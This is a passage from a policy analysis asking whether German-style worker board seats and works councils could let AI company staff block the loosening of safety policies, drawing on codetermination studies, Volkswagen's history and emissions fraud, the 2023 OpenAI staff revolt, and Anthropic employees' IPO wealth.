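A German AI developer could add an entry to its list of transactions that need the supervisory board's consent, covering any change that loosens its safety policy but not one that tightens it. According to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, lawyers generally agree that such lists may include only matters of special importance. A frontier developer's main safety promise would surely qualify, but someone might argue that rewriting a policy is not a "transaction". The company could guard against this by also listing the release of any model above a stated danger threshold. Management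 might then be able to change the policy's text on its own, but it would still need consent to release such a model.

The entry would give the supervisory board a veto, but it would not give one to the workers on the board, because the chair could still break a tie in management's favour. The shareholder side could also use the casting vote to keep the entry off the board's list or to remove it later. An entry in the articles would be harder for the board to remove, because the shareholders control the articles.

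A company covered by the 1976 Act probably could not adopt Volkswagen's two-thirds rule by itself, although that would be the obvious improvement. The Act requires supervisory boards to decide by a majority of the votes cast, with a few named exceptions. Volkswagen can depart from this because the Act explicitly leaves section 4(2) of the Volkswagen law untouched, so another company would probably need its own law to do the same.

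Management can also get around a refusal. Suppose one shareholder member sides with the workers and the board rejects a looser safety policy by 11 to 9. The management board can then take the question to the shareholders' meeting, which can approve the policy with three quarters of the votes cast. Under the Stock Corporation Act, a company's articles cannot require more than that. That majority is hard to reach if ownership is divided. A group with 50.1% of the votes, the share that Anthropic's founders hold on general matters, could not reach it alone unless about a third of all votes were not cast. But a parent company that owns all the shares could override its subsidiary's board whenever it wanted.

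A listed entry would still give worker members advance notice, because the supervisory board would have to see the change before it took effect. Anthropic's rules do not guarantee its staff such notice. The board can also inspect the company's records and hire experts, and any member can demand a meeting, which must take place within two weeks. But members must keep confidential reports and discussions secret. A worker member who learned of a dangerous plan could argue against it in the boardroom, but might break the law by warning colleagues or the press.

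### What works councils can block

Works councils deal with smaller matters than supervisory boards do, but they have more power over some of those matters. The Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a Berlin guide for investors, explains that on some matters the employer only has to inform the council and hear its views, while on others the employer cannot act without the council's agreement or an arbitration board's decision.

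The second kind of right comes close to a veto. If the two sides cannot agree, each appoints the same number of people to a conciliation committee. They also choose an independent chair, or the labour court does if they cannot agree on one. The chair votes only after a tie. The employer may win there, but unlike a shareholder majority on a supervisory board, it does not supply the deciding vote.

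Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act lists the matters on which employers need the works council's agreement, including working hours, holidays, methods of pay, rules of conduct, remote work and devices for monitoring staff. The closest item to safety policy is the prevention of accidents at work and occupational diseases. That item protects the company's workers, but the works council has no say over the release of a model that endangers the public, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon.

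The omission follows from the law's purpose. As the constitutional court noted, works councils mainly make sure that a company takes fair account of employees' interests when it carries out a business decision. They do not usually decide whether the company should make that decision. The Works Constitution Act says that a council may not interfere in management by acting on its own, and it forbids strikes between council and employer. In companies with more than 100 permanent employees, a finance committee appointed by the council can ask about production and investment plans. Management must answer and discuss the plans, but it can withhold documents that would put trade secrets at risk, which might include much of what a safety researcher would want to see.

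The law requires an employer to tell the works council in good time if it plans to use artificial intelligence (AI) in working procedures, and the council may bring in an expert to assess the AI. If the employer uses AI to draft guidelines for hiring, transfers or dismissals, it needs the council's approval for them. These provisions cover the AI that a company uses on its own staff, not the AI it sells.

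A works council could, however, delay some changes that would make a safety policy stricter. Safety policies increasingly include security measures against threats from a company's own employees, and Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of its critical development work. If this logging monitored the behaviour of staff in Germany, the employer would need the works council's agreement or a ruling from the conciliation committee. The council might have good reasons to object, such as privacy, but its only firm power over the safety policy would then be to delay one of the policy's protections.

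Councils can do more for employees who speak out. An employer must consult the works council before every dismissal and explain its reasons, and a dismissal without this step is void. Under this rule, Google would have had to consult the council before dismissals like those over Project Nimbus. The council has up to three days to object to an instant dismissal and a week to object to an ordinary one. It cannot usually stop a dismissal, but if it objects to an ordinary one on certain grounds and the employee sues, the employee can generally stay in the job until the court decides. Council members have stronger protection, since the employer needs the consent of the council or a court to dismiss one of them instantly.

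The law also applies when a company tries to escape its staff by moving or closing an important department. Management has to consult the works council and try to reach an agreement. If they cannot agree on compensation for the employees who lose out, the conciliation committee can impose a plan. The move can still go ahead, so an AI developer could transfer its most advanced research elsewhere if it was willing to pay the compensation.

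### Whether the law reaches AI developers

No leading AI developer has to give workers seats on the board that approves its safety policy. The 1976 Act applies only to companies with certain German legal forms, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, are American corporations. Each could employ 10,000 people in Germany without having to give workers seats on its American board.

The Act can apply to a foreign group's German subsidiaries. If the group controls them through a German company, the Act treats that company as the head of a group and counts the employees of the businesses below it. In practice, only staff in Germany count towards the thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have 2,000 employees there. Google, which has been in the country much longer, may come closer. The 2004 Act has a lower threshold of 500 employees, but it counts a subsidiary's staff only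 if the parent has a formal control agreement with the subsidiary or has absorbed it into its own structure.

If a developer's German subsidiary had enough employees to require worker board members, those members would oversee the subsidiary's managers, so German staff would not have a vote on the safety policy. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court observed that codetermination in a subsidiary matters less as the parent company makes more of the decisions. Safety policies are an extreme case because a developer writes one policy for the models it sells worldwide.

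A developer that moved its headquarters to Germany could still try to avoid the 1976 Act. The Act exempts companies that directly and mainly pursue scientific or charitable aims. An AI laboratory might claim this exemption, but the claim would be hard to defend if it sold subscriptions to millions of customers. The developer could also become a European company (SE), a legal form the Act does not list, and negotiate worker participation under separate rules.

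Works councils are easier to set up, because the law covers workplaces in Germany regardless of who owns them. Staff at an American developer's Munich or Berlin office could elect one now. They would gain a say over their hours and how the company monitors them, but the board in California would still decide the safety policy.

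## What worker board members have used their power for

No leading AI developer has worker board members, so the evidence on how they behave comes from other industries, mostly in Germany. Economists have mainly studied whether these members raise wages or deter investors. Those questions have little to do with AI safety, but the answers help show how much power the seats carry. The few cases in which workers could affect people outside the company are better evidence of how they might use that power.

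### Small effects from a minority of seats

Simple comparisons of companies with and without worker board members are misleading because the two groups differ in many other ways. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) used Norwegian records covering about 1.5 million workers and 128,000 firms between 2004 and 2014. Employees who moved to a firm with worker directors gained about 4% in pay, compared with colleagues who moved between firms without them. Those who moved the other way lost about 3%. When a firm's value added (its revenue minus the cost of its inputs) fell by 10%, wages fell by only 0.2% in firms with worker directors, compared with 0.9% in firms without them.

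Norwegian firms with worker directors pay more because they tend to be larger and more unionised, not because of the directors. Once Blandhol and colleagues allowed for firm size and union membership, the wage advantage disappeared. Norwegian employees gain a right to board seats when their firm reaches 30 employees, and the share of firms with worker directors jumps at that size, but wages do not.

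A German reform came closer to an experiment. Until 1994, nearly all German stock corporations, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. Parliament then abolished this rule for companies with up to 500 employees that were incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, while older companies had to keep their worker members. Politicians reached this compromise only weeks before the law passed, so founders had little chance to avoid the rule by delaying incorporation.

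*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared 229 stock corporations founded within two years before or after the cutoff. As a check, it used more than 12,000 limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed. Its estimates of how much worker seats raised pay, adjusted for the kind of people each firm employed, ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%. None differed clearly from zero, and the simplest comparison ruled out an effect above about 4%. Workers did not get a larger share of the company's income either.

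In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with control rights would begin "eating it up", consuming the firm's assets until nobody wanted to invest in it. Jäger and colleagues found no sign of this. Companies with worker members had roughly 55% to 80% more fixed assets per employee, depending on the comparison, which is the opposite of what Jensen and Meckling predicted. However, these estimates are very imprecise, and even the largest is compatible with a true difference of only 5%.

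This is probably the most convincing study of German board seats, because a company's date of incorporation had so little to do with anything else about it. But the study tests a weak form of power, since it compares companies where workers held a third of the seats with companies where they held none. The firms were also mostly small. Fewer than 7% of the stock corporations founded after the reform ever reached 500 employees.

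Finland gave its workers even less authority. Since 1991, employees of firms with at least 150 staff have had a right to representation, but they have to negotiate its form with management. Most firms settled on an advisory council. If the talks fail, workers can claim a fifth of the seats on whichever board or management body the firm chooses.

*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compared firms above and below 150 employees, before and after the law. Labour productivity rose by about 7% in the firms the law covered. Involuntary departures into joblessness fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14%, during a deep recession. The worker representatives interviewed for the paper did not think they had any direct power over decisions. They saw their job as improving communication, and their main aims included avoiding layoffs.

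The Finnish law did not clearly reduce voluntary departures, although Hirschman's theory suggests that people with a voice have less reason to leave. If AI companies are similar, a modest formal say over safety policy might not keep cautious researchers from resigning. A veto might keep more of them, since a Finnish advisory council could not block decisions.

France offers a way to test whether worker directors achieve so little in northern Europe because labour relations there are already friendly, since French labour relations are much more hostile. A 2015 law extended the right to one or two worker directors to private companies with at least 1,000 employees in France. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025), in *A Seat at the Table*, compared companies just above and below this size. In most of their comparisons, the share of staff on fixed-term contracts fell by 1 to 2 percentage points,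 from about 5%. Wages did not clearly change, and the companies performed no worse.

### Why the effects are small

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) also looked for effects on whole economies and found none. It covered 10 major reforms in 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. Wage growth, workers' share of national income, productivity growth and growth in income per person were all about what one would expect without the reforms. Estimates for whole countries have wide margins of error, so this is weaker evidence than the studies of individual firms.

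Jäger and Schoefer offer three explanations for the limited effects in their April 2026 overview, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*. The laws give workers little authority, since shareholders can nearly always outvote them. Many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, so formal seats add little. Unions, sectoral wage agreements and labour laws may also already deal with the problems that board seats could solve.

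If minority board seats have almost no effect mainly because worker directors lack authority, these studies are weak evidence about a staff consent rule. A veto would give employees that authority and could have large effects, good or bad. If the main reason is instead that workers are already consulted informally, the findings carry over better. AI researchers already have considerable informal influence, as the staff reaction to the super PAC donation by OpenAI's president showed. A formal vote might often add little, because management would already have dropped the changes that staff opposed.

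### Larger effects from half the seats

The studies that find bigger effects mostly compare large companies, where workers hold half of the supervisory board's seats, with somewhat smaller ones, where they hold a third. In *Capital, Labor, and The Firm*, Gorton and Schmid (2004) found that companies with equal representation traded at a 31% discount to those with one-third representation. The 2002 revision of their earlier paper, *Class Struggle inside the Firm* (2000), put the discount at 26%. Companies with equal representation also employed more people and paid their managers in ways that gave them less reason to pursue shareholders' interests. Shareholders responded by making the companies borrow more, which commits cash to creditors before anyone else can claim it.

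Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, reached a more favorable conclusion. Their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2018) describes a sample of the 100 largest listed German firms between 1990 and 2008, with data on each of their workplaces. Employees of firms with equal representation earned 3.3% less on average, but in return they got something like insurance against layoffs. When other firms in the same industry laid off more than 5% of their staff, firms with equal representation made no significant layoffs. Shareholders were neither better nor worse off.

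The two studies seem to contradict each other about shareholders. Workers hold half the seats only in the larger companies, so a difference that seems to come from the seats may come from size. Gorton and Schmid adjusted for size, but they had nothing like the 1994 reform, which divided companies into groups almost at random.

Older studies compared companies before and after the 1976 law, and their results differed even more. In their survey of this work, Gorton and Schmid mention one study of 68 companies that found productivity had fallen by 19.7% and another of 28 companies that found a higher return on assets. Other events also affected German industry in those years, including a second oil shock.

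Some researchers think a moderate number of worker seats works best. Fauver and Fuerst (2006), in *Does good corporate governance include employee representation?*, argue that workers bring first-hand knowledge of operations to the board. They found that worker members monitored management well and reduced agency costs, the losses from managers serving themselves instead of the owners. In their review *Worker Directors*, Addison and Schnabel (2009) took such findings as a sign that good corporate governance might include worker members, but thought the best share was probably below half.

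"Best" here means best for the company's value, which is a poor guide to safety. If worker members persuaded a company not to sell a profitable but dangerous product, its share price would fall, and an economist would record that as a cost of codetermination. The 31% discount could in principle reflect such restraint, but the longer payrolls suggest that worker members instead protected jobs that shareholders would have cut.

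Gorton and Schmid's survey also cites a 1987 study of 64 firms by Giuseppe Benelli, Claudio Loderer and Thomas Lys, which found that share returns varied less after the codetermination laws. That would fit a preference for less risky investments. Workers have good reason to avoid risks to the company that employs them, but a product can be very safe for its maker while harming other people.

Kim and colleagues found that worker board members insured skilled employees against layoffs, but not unskilled manual workers. People outside the company don't vote for worker members, so they could reasonably expect less protection.

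### Pollution and the end of coal

There is less research on environmental conduct than on pay. *Board-level codetermination: A driving force for corporate social responsibility in German companies?* (Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols, 2019) found that companies with stronger codetermination were more likely to adopt substantive policies, such as concrete targets for cutting emissions. This is a correlation, so it has the same weakness as the raw Norwegian wage figures. It also concerns companies' promises more than their conduct. In September 2015, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index ranked Volkswagen as the world's most sustainable carmaker, about a week before American regulators exposed its emissions fraud.

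German coal is a harder test, because protecting the public meant closing the plants where union members worked. Lignite, the soft brown coal that Germany mines in the Rhineland and the east, is among the most carbon-intensive fuels. The unions were well placed to influence the companies that burned it. Frank Bsirske, who led the service workers' union Verdi, was also deputy chair of the supervisory board of RWE, the largest lignite company.

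In March 2015 Germany's economy ministry proposed a levy on the emissions of old coal plants, meant to save 22 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Verdi and the mining union IG BCE fought it, and in April about 15,000 people demonstrated in Berlin. By July the government had dropped the levy and agreed instead to pay the companies to move some of their lignite plants into a reserve before closing them.

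The unions later accepted an end to coal, on terms that protected their members. They had seats on a government commission that also included companies, environmental groups and coal regions. In January 2019 it recommended closing the last coal plant by 2038 and spending around €40 billion on the affected regions. Only one member voted against the plan. The law that followed in 2020 also paid older coal workers to retire early. In 2022 RWE and the government brought the end of coal in the Rhineland forward to 2030.

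One can read this as obstruction or as a decent bargain, since without the compensation the exit might have been slower or collapsed after an election. But the unions treated the closures as a loss for which their members deserved compensation. Supervisory boards keep their discussions secret, so it is also hard to tell what the worker members did in the boardroom. The demonstrations and the commission were public, but they had more to do with the unions' political influence than with their board seats.

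### Volkswagen's bargains

Volkswagen's workers have more formal power than most, because building or moving a plant requires a two-thirds majority of the supervisory board, which their ten members can deny. They also have an ally in the state of Lower Saxony, which holds 20% of the shareholder votes and two board seats, and whose politicians need the votes of many Volkswagen employees. Together, the workers and the state hold 12 of the 20 board seats, a majority.

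The workforce has used its strength mainly to trade pay, hours and future jobs for protection from layoffs.

| Year | What workers accepted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | A working week of 28.8 hours instead of 36, with lower annual pay | Protection from layoffs when about 30,000 jobs were at risk |
| 2016 | 23,000 fewer jobs in Germany, without forced layoffs | No compulsory layoffs until the end of 2025, and electric car work for German plants |
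| 2024 | More than 35,000 fewer jobs by 2030, less production capacity and forgone pay rises | No compulsory layoffs until the end of 2030, and no immediate plant closures |

The last of these deals followed an open dispute. In September 2024 Volkswagen cancelled a job guarantee that had lasted since 1994 and warned that it might close plants in Germany for the first time. About 100,000 employees joined short strikes in December before the company and IG Metall reached their agreement on the 20th. Under the agreement, the small Dresden plant stopped making cars at the end of 2025.

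The board seats do not deserve all the credit for this. IG Metall negotiated the agreements and could call strikes, and the two-thirds rule has no provision on closing plants. But a management that needs the worker members' consent for its next factory has a strong reason to settle. A veto over one subject gave workers influence over others, through the kind of side deal that Tsebelis leaves out of his theory. AI staff could likewise trade their consent to a looser safety policy for concessions on other subjects, which would delay the change but do nothing else for safety.

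Worker members once threatened to use the plant veto on behalf of people who could not vote for them. In February 2014 employees at Volkswagen's factory in Chattanooga, Tennessee, narrowly rejected the United Auto Workers union, after local Republican politicians had campaigned against it. Bernd Osterloh, who led Volkswagen's works council and sat on the supervisory board, warned that the worker side would find it hard to approve another plant in the American South if workers there had no codetermination. The threat had little effect, and in July Volkswagen announced that it would expand the Chattanooga plant to build a new SUV. Osterloh was also defending fellow employees, who are much closer to a German works council's usual concerns than people who breathe the cars' exhaust.

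Management has also bought favour with the representatives. Osterloh's predecessor, Klaus Volkert, received nearly €2 million in secret bonuses, and the company paid for luxury trips and prostitutes. Volkert resigned in 2005, and a court later sentenced him to two years and nine months in prison. The personnel director, Peter Hartz, received a suspended sentence. A few elected representatives are much easier to corrupt than thousands of employees voting in secret.

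### The emissions fraud

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About 480,000 of these cars were in the United States, out of around 11 million worldwide. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the extra pollution from the American cars alone would cause about 60 early deaths.

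The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within days. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States, and the affair has cost it more than €30 billion. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers and sent two of them to prison.

Five months before the exposure, the worker members helped save Winterkorn's job. Ferdinand Piëch, the chair of the supervisory board and a member of one of the two families that control the company, tried to push him out. The worker members, Lower Saxony and Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche supported Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned. The public dispute was not about emissions. Piëch reportedly told investigators later that early in 2015 he had warned several board members, including Osterloh, about a possible problem with the diesels, but those members denied it.

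Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen (2015), in *The Bug at Volkswagen*, blame the structure of the board. In their view, its three dominant groups each had interests other than honest management: the families wanted control, the state wanted employment in Lower Saxony, and the workers wanted jobs and good wages. Hardly anyone on the board was independent of all three. Worker members also had a conflict of interest, because they were supposed to supervise the managers who decided on their colleagues' jobs. A chief executive who kept the German factories busy could therefore expect few difficult questions from the worker members, who held half the seats.

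The argument plausibly explains why nobody looked very hard, but it is less convincing as a case against worker seats in particular. The Porsche and Piëch families held just over half the votes and could choose most of the shareholder members, so they could have elected independent experts if they had wanted to. A family that puts its own members on the board and dominates the choice of chair can weaken oversight even if workers have no seats.

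Boards without worker members have also missed cheating and hidden dangers at their companies. Cummins, an American engine maker, agreed in December 2023 to pay a penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act, over claims that it had fitted emissions-cheating devices to hundreds of thousands of pickup truck engines. It did not admit wrongdoing. General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that it eventually linked to 124 deaths. These cases don't show whether worker members make such failures more or less likely. That would require comparing many companies, including those where nothing went wrong.

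Volkswagen's worker board members had a strong interest in preventing a fraud that could ruin their employer, and job cuts came in 2016, only a year after the fraud became public. But they, like the shareholder members, depended largely on management for information, and the engineers who knew about the software were far from the boardroom. Outside researchers working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, found the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust emissions on ordinary roads in 2013.

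### How far the comparison reaches

Of the evidence from Germany, the bargaining patterns apply best to AI companies. Worker board members with a say over one decision used it to get things they wanted elsewhere, and they mostly wanted what the employees who elected them wanted. There is little sign that holding a seat led them to protect the public. Any plan to protect safety through staff consent therefore depends on staff already caring about the danger.

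The 1994 reform gives good evidence against the fear that worker power drives away investment, but only for small companies where workers hold a third of the seats. This evidence applies less well to a frontier AI developer, because the developer has to raise tens of billions of dollars and a staff veto would give workers more power than they had in that study. Investors might accept a veto that covers only the loosening of a safety policy more easily than one over wages or factories, but nobody has tested this.

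German worker members also represented people who had different reasons for taking their jobs than many AI researchers do. Wolfsburg assembly workers did not take theirs out of concern about nitrogen oxides. If Amodei is right, many AI researchers chose their employer partly for its safety practices. Those who believe Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction also think their own lives are at stake, whereas a diesel engineer could expect most of the harm from the exhaust to fall on strangers.

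AI staff may also know more about the dangers. At Volkswagen, the people who understood the software were not the ones who voted on the board. Under a staff consent rule, the researchers who test a model would vote on the policy that governs it. They would still be a minority in a company with large sales and engineering departments, and most of their colleagues might know little beyond what is in the redacted reports.

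AI employees would also have different reasons for wanting a release than Volkswagen's workers had for wanting a new model. Volkswagen's worker board members rarely held enough shares to care much about the share price. They spoke for towns that depended on a factory, where a cancelled model could mean years of unemployment. An AI researcher can usually find another well-paid job, so a delayed release threatens the value of their shares more than their livelihood.

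## Whether staff would vote for caution or for release

A staff veto protects a safety policy only if enough staff want the policy to stay strict. In the worked example, the veto blocked all loosening when the median employee's ideal was 75 and none when it was 45. It is easier to find out what AI staff own than how they would vote. The two largest displays of staff opinion seem to contradict each other. In 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI pushed to bring back a chief executive who was releasing products quickly, while in 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading companies asked for the means to slow AI down.

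### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter of protest, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised a job to anyone who came, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever signed, although as a director he had helped to dismiss Altman. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported that Mira Murati, who had briefly been interim chief executive, also signed. Altman got his job back late on Tuesday.

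Employees had a financial reason to sign. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were planning to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages when the board fired Altman, and that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected no sale or a lower price. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive pressed ahead on the assumption that he would return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

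Once he did, the sale was back on, and The Information reported that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. If current employees had sold the whole billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. The true average was probably lower, because other shareholders could sell too.

Moving to Microsoft would not have replaced that money. Wccftech reports that Microsoft had only verbally promised to match employees' pay, and that one employee doubted the company would make up for lost equity. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) describes staff as unenthusiastic about Microsoft, which they thought slow and bureaucratic. The threat to leave was therefore partly a bluff, and the directors were at first prepared to test it.

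Some employees also felt pressure to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling superintelligent AI, refused. He agreed that the directors should go, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them. OpenAI fired him some months later, officially for leaking information. He says the company had first questioned him about his team's loyalty and his actions during the revolt. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8* (2024), argues that the near-unanimous result is meaningless if people who refused to sign suffered for it, because many may have signed to protect themselves.

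Gizmode's *We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter* reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, has said people at the company feared his retaliation. Such fear could turn a solid majority into 97%, but it is harder to see how it could create a majority over one weekend, when Altman had just lost his job.

Fear that the company would collapse probably explains more, because it moved even people who distrusted Altman. Several of them testified in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial:

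- Sutskever had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He told the court that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as reported by Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.
- Murati said that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed a safety review. She backed his return anyway because she saw a catastrophic risk of the company falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.
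- Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, expected that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about AI safety. Sarkariforms carries an account of her testimony.

This fear also grew as more people signed. Once several hundred had threatened to leave, anyone who stayed could expect an almost empty company and nearly worthless shares, so signing became the sensible choice even for someone who wished nobody had started the letter.

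The directors made matters worse by explaining very little. Toner says that employees heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or the destruction of the company, according to Techyes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board had heard that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were telephoning employees to tell them of an "evil coup", Piedmont Exedra reported. If those reports were right, staff were getting a vivid account from Altman's side and almost no explanation from the board.

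None of this amounts to a vote on safety policy, because nobody had proposed changing a safety rule. According to OpenAI, the independent review found that concerns about safety or the pace of development did not motivate the dismissal. An employee could sign the letter and still want stricter safeguards, as Campbell apparently did.

The revolt had consequences for safety. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience with safety. By the end of 2024 OpenAI was also closing Campbell's team, which studied how to prepare for AI as capable as people. She says about half its members left the company instead of taking another job there.

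In 2023, fear for the company's survival brought together employees who cared about their shares and employees who cared about safety. Employees could easily come to see their choice the same way under a staff consent rule. A management that wants to loosen its safety policy can present the change as necessary for survival, arguing that without it the company will fall behind and lose its money, its best people and its safety research. Anthropic made a similar argument when it gave up its central promise in February 2026.

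### What a delay would cost an employee

By the time Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its employees had far more at stake financially than OpenAI's staff had in 2023. They held an estimated $232 billion of equity at the offer price of $83 a share, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). That is an average of roughly $44 million for each of about 5,300 employees. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose about $4.4 million on paper.

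The 10% is only an assumption. For comparison, the shares fell 13% on their first day, from $111.50 at the opening to $97.17 at the close (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires*, 2026). A delay might also raise the price, if investors thought it had prevented an expensive accident.

Fore's figure of $232 billion seems to combine employees' stock options with their other equity awards. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. That price averaged $2.91, so each option was worth about $80 at flotation. The options were therefore worth about $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion, for a total of $235 billion, which is close to Fore's figure.

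Company totals of this kind usually include unvested awards and some that former employees still hold, but leave out shares that employees already own outright. Dividing the total by the current headcount could therefore give a figure that is too high or too low.

Each of the seven co-founders has a stake of about $19.9 billion, probably in shares that they own outright and that the total doesn't include. If the total did include those shares, the co-founders would account for $139 billion of it, and everyone else's stake would average about $17.5 million.

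An average is also a poor guide to a vote, because a few hundred early employees pull it up. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million, though Fore puts the second group at at least 400. About 5,100 people, or 96% of the staff, hold more than $1 million, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026). These numbers come from a model, not from company records. If they are roughly right, slightly more than half the staff have over $10 million, so the median employee has close to $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

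Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading. They can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Anyone who sells the full 45% has less to lose from a later fall in the price.

| Employee | Equity at $83 a share | Loss if the price falls 10% | Same loss after selling 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $44 million | $4.4 million | $2.4 million |
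| Median (estimated) | About $10 million | About $1 million | About $0.55 million |

A single vote rarely decides a ballot of thousands, so an employee risks little by voting for the delay, even if the delay itself would cost them a million dollars or more. If the chance that one vote is decisive is 1 in 1,000, voting for the delay costs the median employee an expected $1,000 and the average employee $4,400. Many people with that much money would pay as much to follow their conscience. A secret vote is also a much cheaper way to act on a worry than resigning in protest, because an employee who resigns is certain to lose any unvested shares.

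Money could still influence the result by changing what people believe. Someone whose family is about to buy a house with the proceeds may find the arguments for release a little more convincing than they otherwise would. Bengio admitted to something similar in his own career.

Pledges to donate equity don't remove the incentive to want a high share price either. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their equity. If the share price fell by 10%, a founder with $19.9 billion would lose about $2 billion on paper, of which $1.6 billion would otherwise have gone to charity. The pledge weakens the selfish reason to want a high price, but a founder who expects the donations to save lives might want one even more.

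The founders' pledge doesn't bind other employees. Many plan to buy family homes and support relatives, and some are considering charitable gifts worth millions, according to *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting.

OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, when it was preparing its own flotation, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. The share held by its staff is less clear. Before a flotation, employees can turn shares into cash mainly through sales that the company and its investors arrange, like the one in 2023. Delaying a release shortly before such a sale, or before the flotation, could be especially unwelcome. Google DeepMind's staff probably have less money at stake in any one model, because Alphabet's share price also depends on advertising, cloud computing and other businesses.

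### Whether wealth frees people to be careful

One could also argue that employees who are already rich are freer to be cautious. Someone with $10 million can ignore a disapproving manager, and a second $10 million would change their life much less than the first. Some people have given up or risked money without that security. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested.

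But wealth held in company stock falls with the share price. Economists often assume that equal percentage changes in wealth matter about equally to people, rich or not. On that assumption, a 10% fall in the share price hurts someone with $100 million of stock as much as someone with $10 million, if neither owns anything else. An employee who has sold stock and moved 45% of their wealth into other investments loses 5.5% of the total instead of 10%.

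If so, many of Anthropic's staff should find it easier to vote for caution in 2027 than they would have at the flotation. Employees who joined after 2024 will have to wait longer, because much of their stock has probably not vested. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so these newer employees make up at least four in five of its staff.

Employees who are financially secure enough to vote for caution can also afford to quit. If the most worried leave first, the remaining staff will be less cautious on average, even if nobody changes their mind. These departures could cancel out the added caution that financial security allows, and nobody seems to know which effect is larger.

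Eleven days after going public, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The executives who made that decision include some of the company's largest shareholders, so a large stake evidently doesn't rule out caution. But the executives could expect credit for the pause, and employees had no vote on it, so the pause is weak evidence of how staff would have voted.

### What 1,171 signatures show

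*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that AI employees published in July 2026, is the largest expression of concern by the industry's staff. Its signatories warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to back an international effort to create the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

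Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 people signed the letter on the first day, and the total later reached 1,171. By one account, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. Stan adds that the signatories wanted the option of a pause or slowdown in case AI outran the people building it, but the letter did not call for either now.

The letter's 1,171 signatories were self-selected and came from several companies. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only 22% of its staff in November. Nobody can tell how many of the people who didn't sign disagreed with the letter, never saw it or dislike signing letters in general.

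Signing was also safe, because employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed the letter. Employees could have felt peer pressure, as some of OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but this time in favour of caution.

More importantly, the signatories addressed a government and had in mind a slowdown across the whole frontier, so no company would fall behind another. People voting on whether to loosen a safety policy have the harder task of deciding whether their own company should keep a promise that its rivals have not made.

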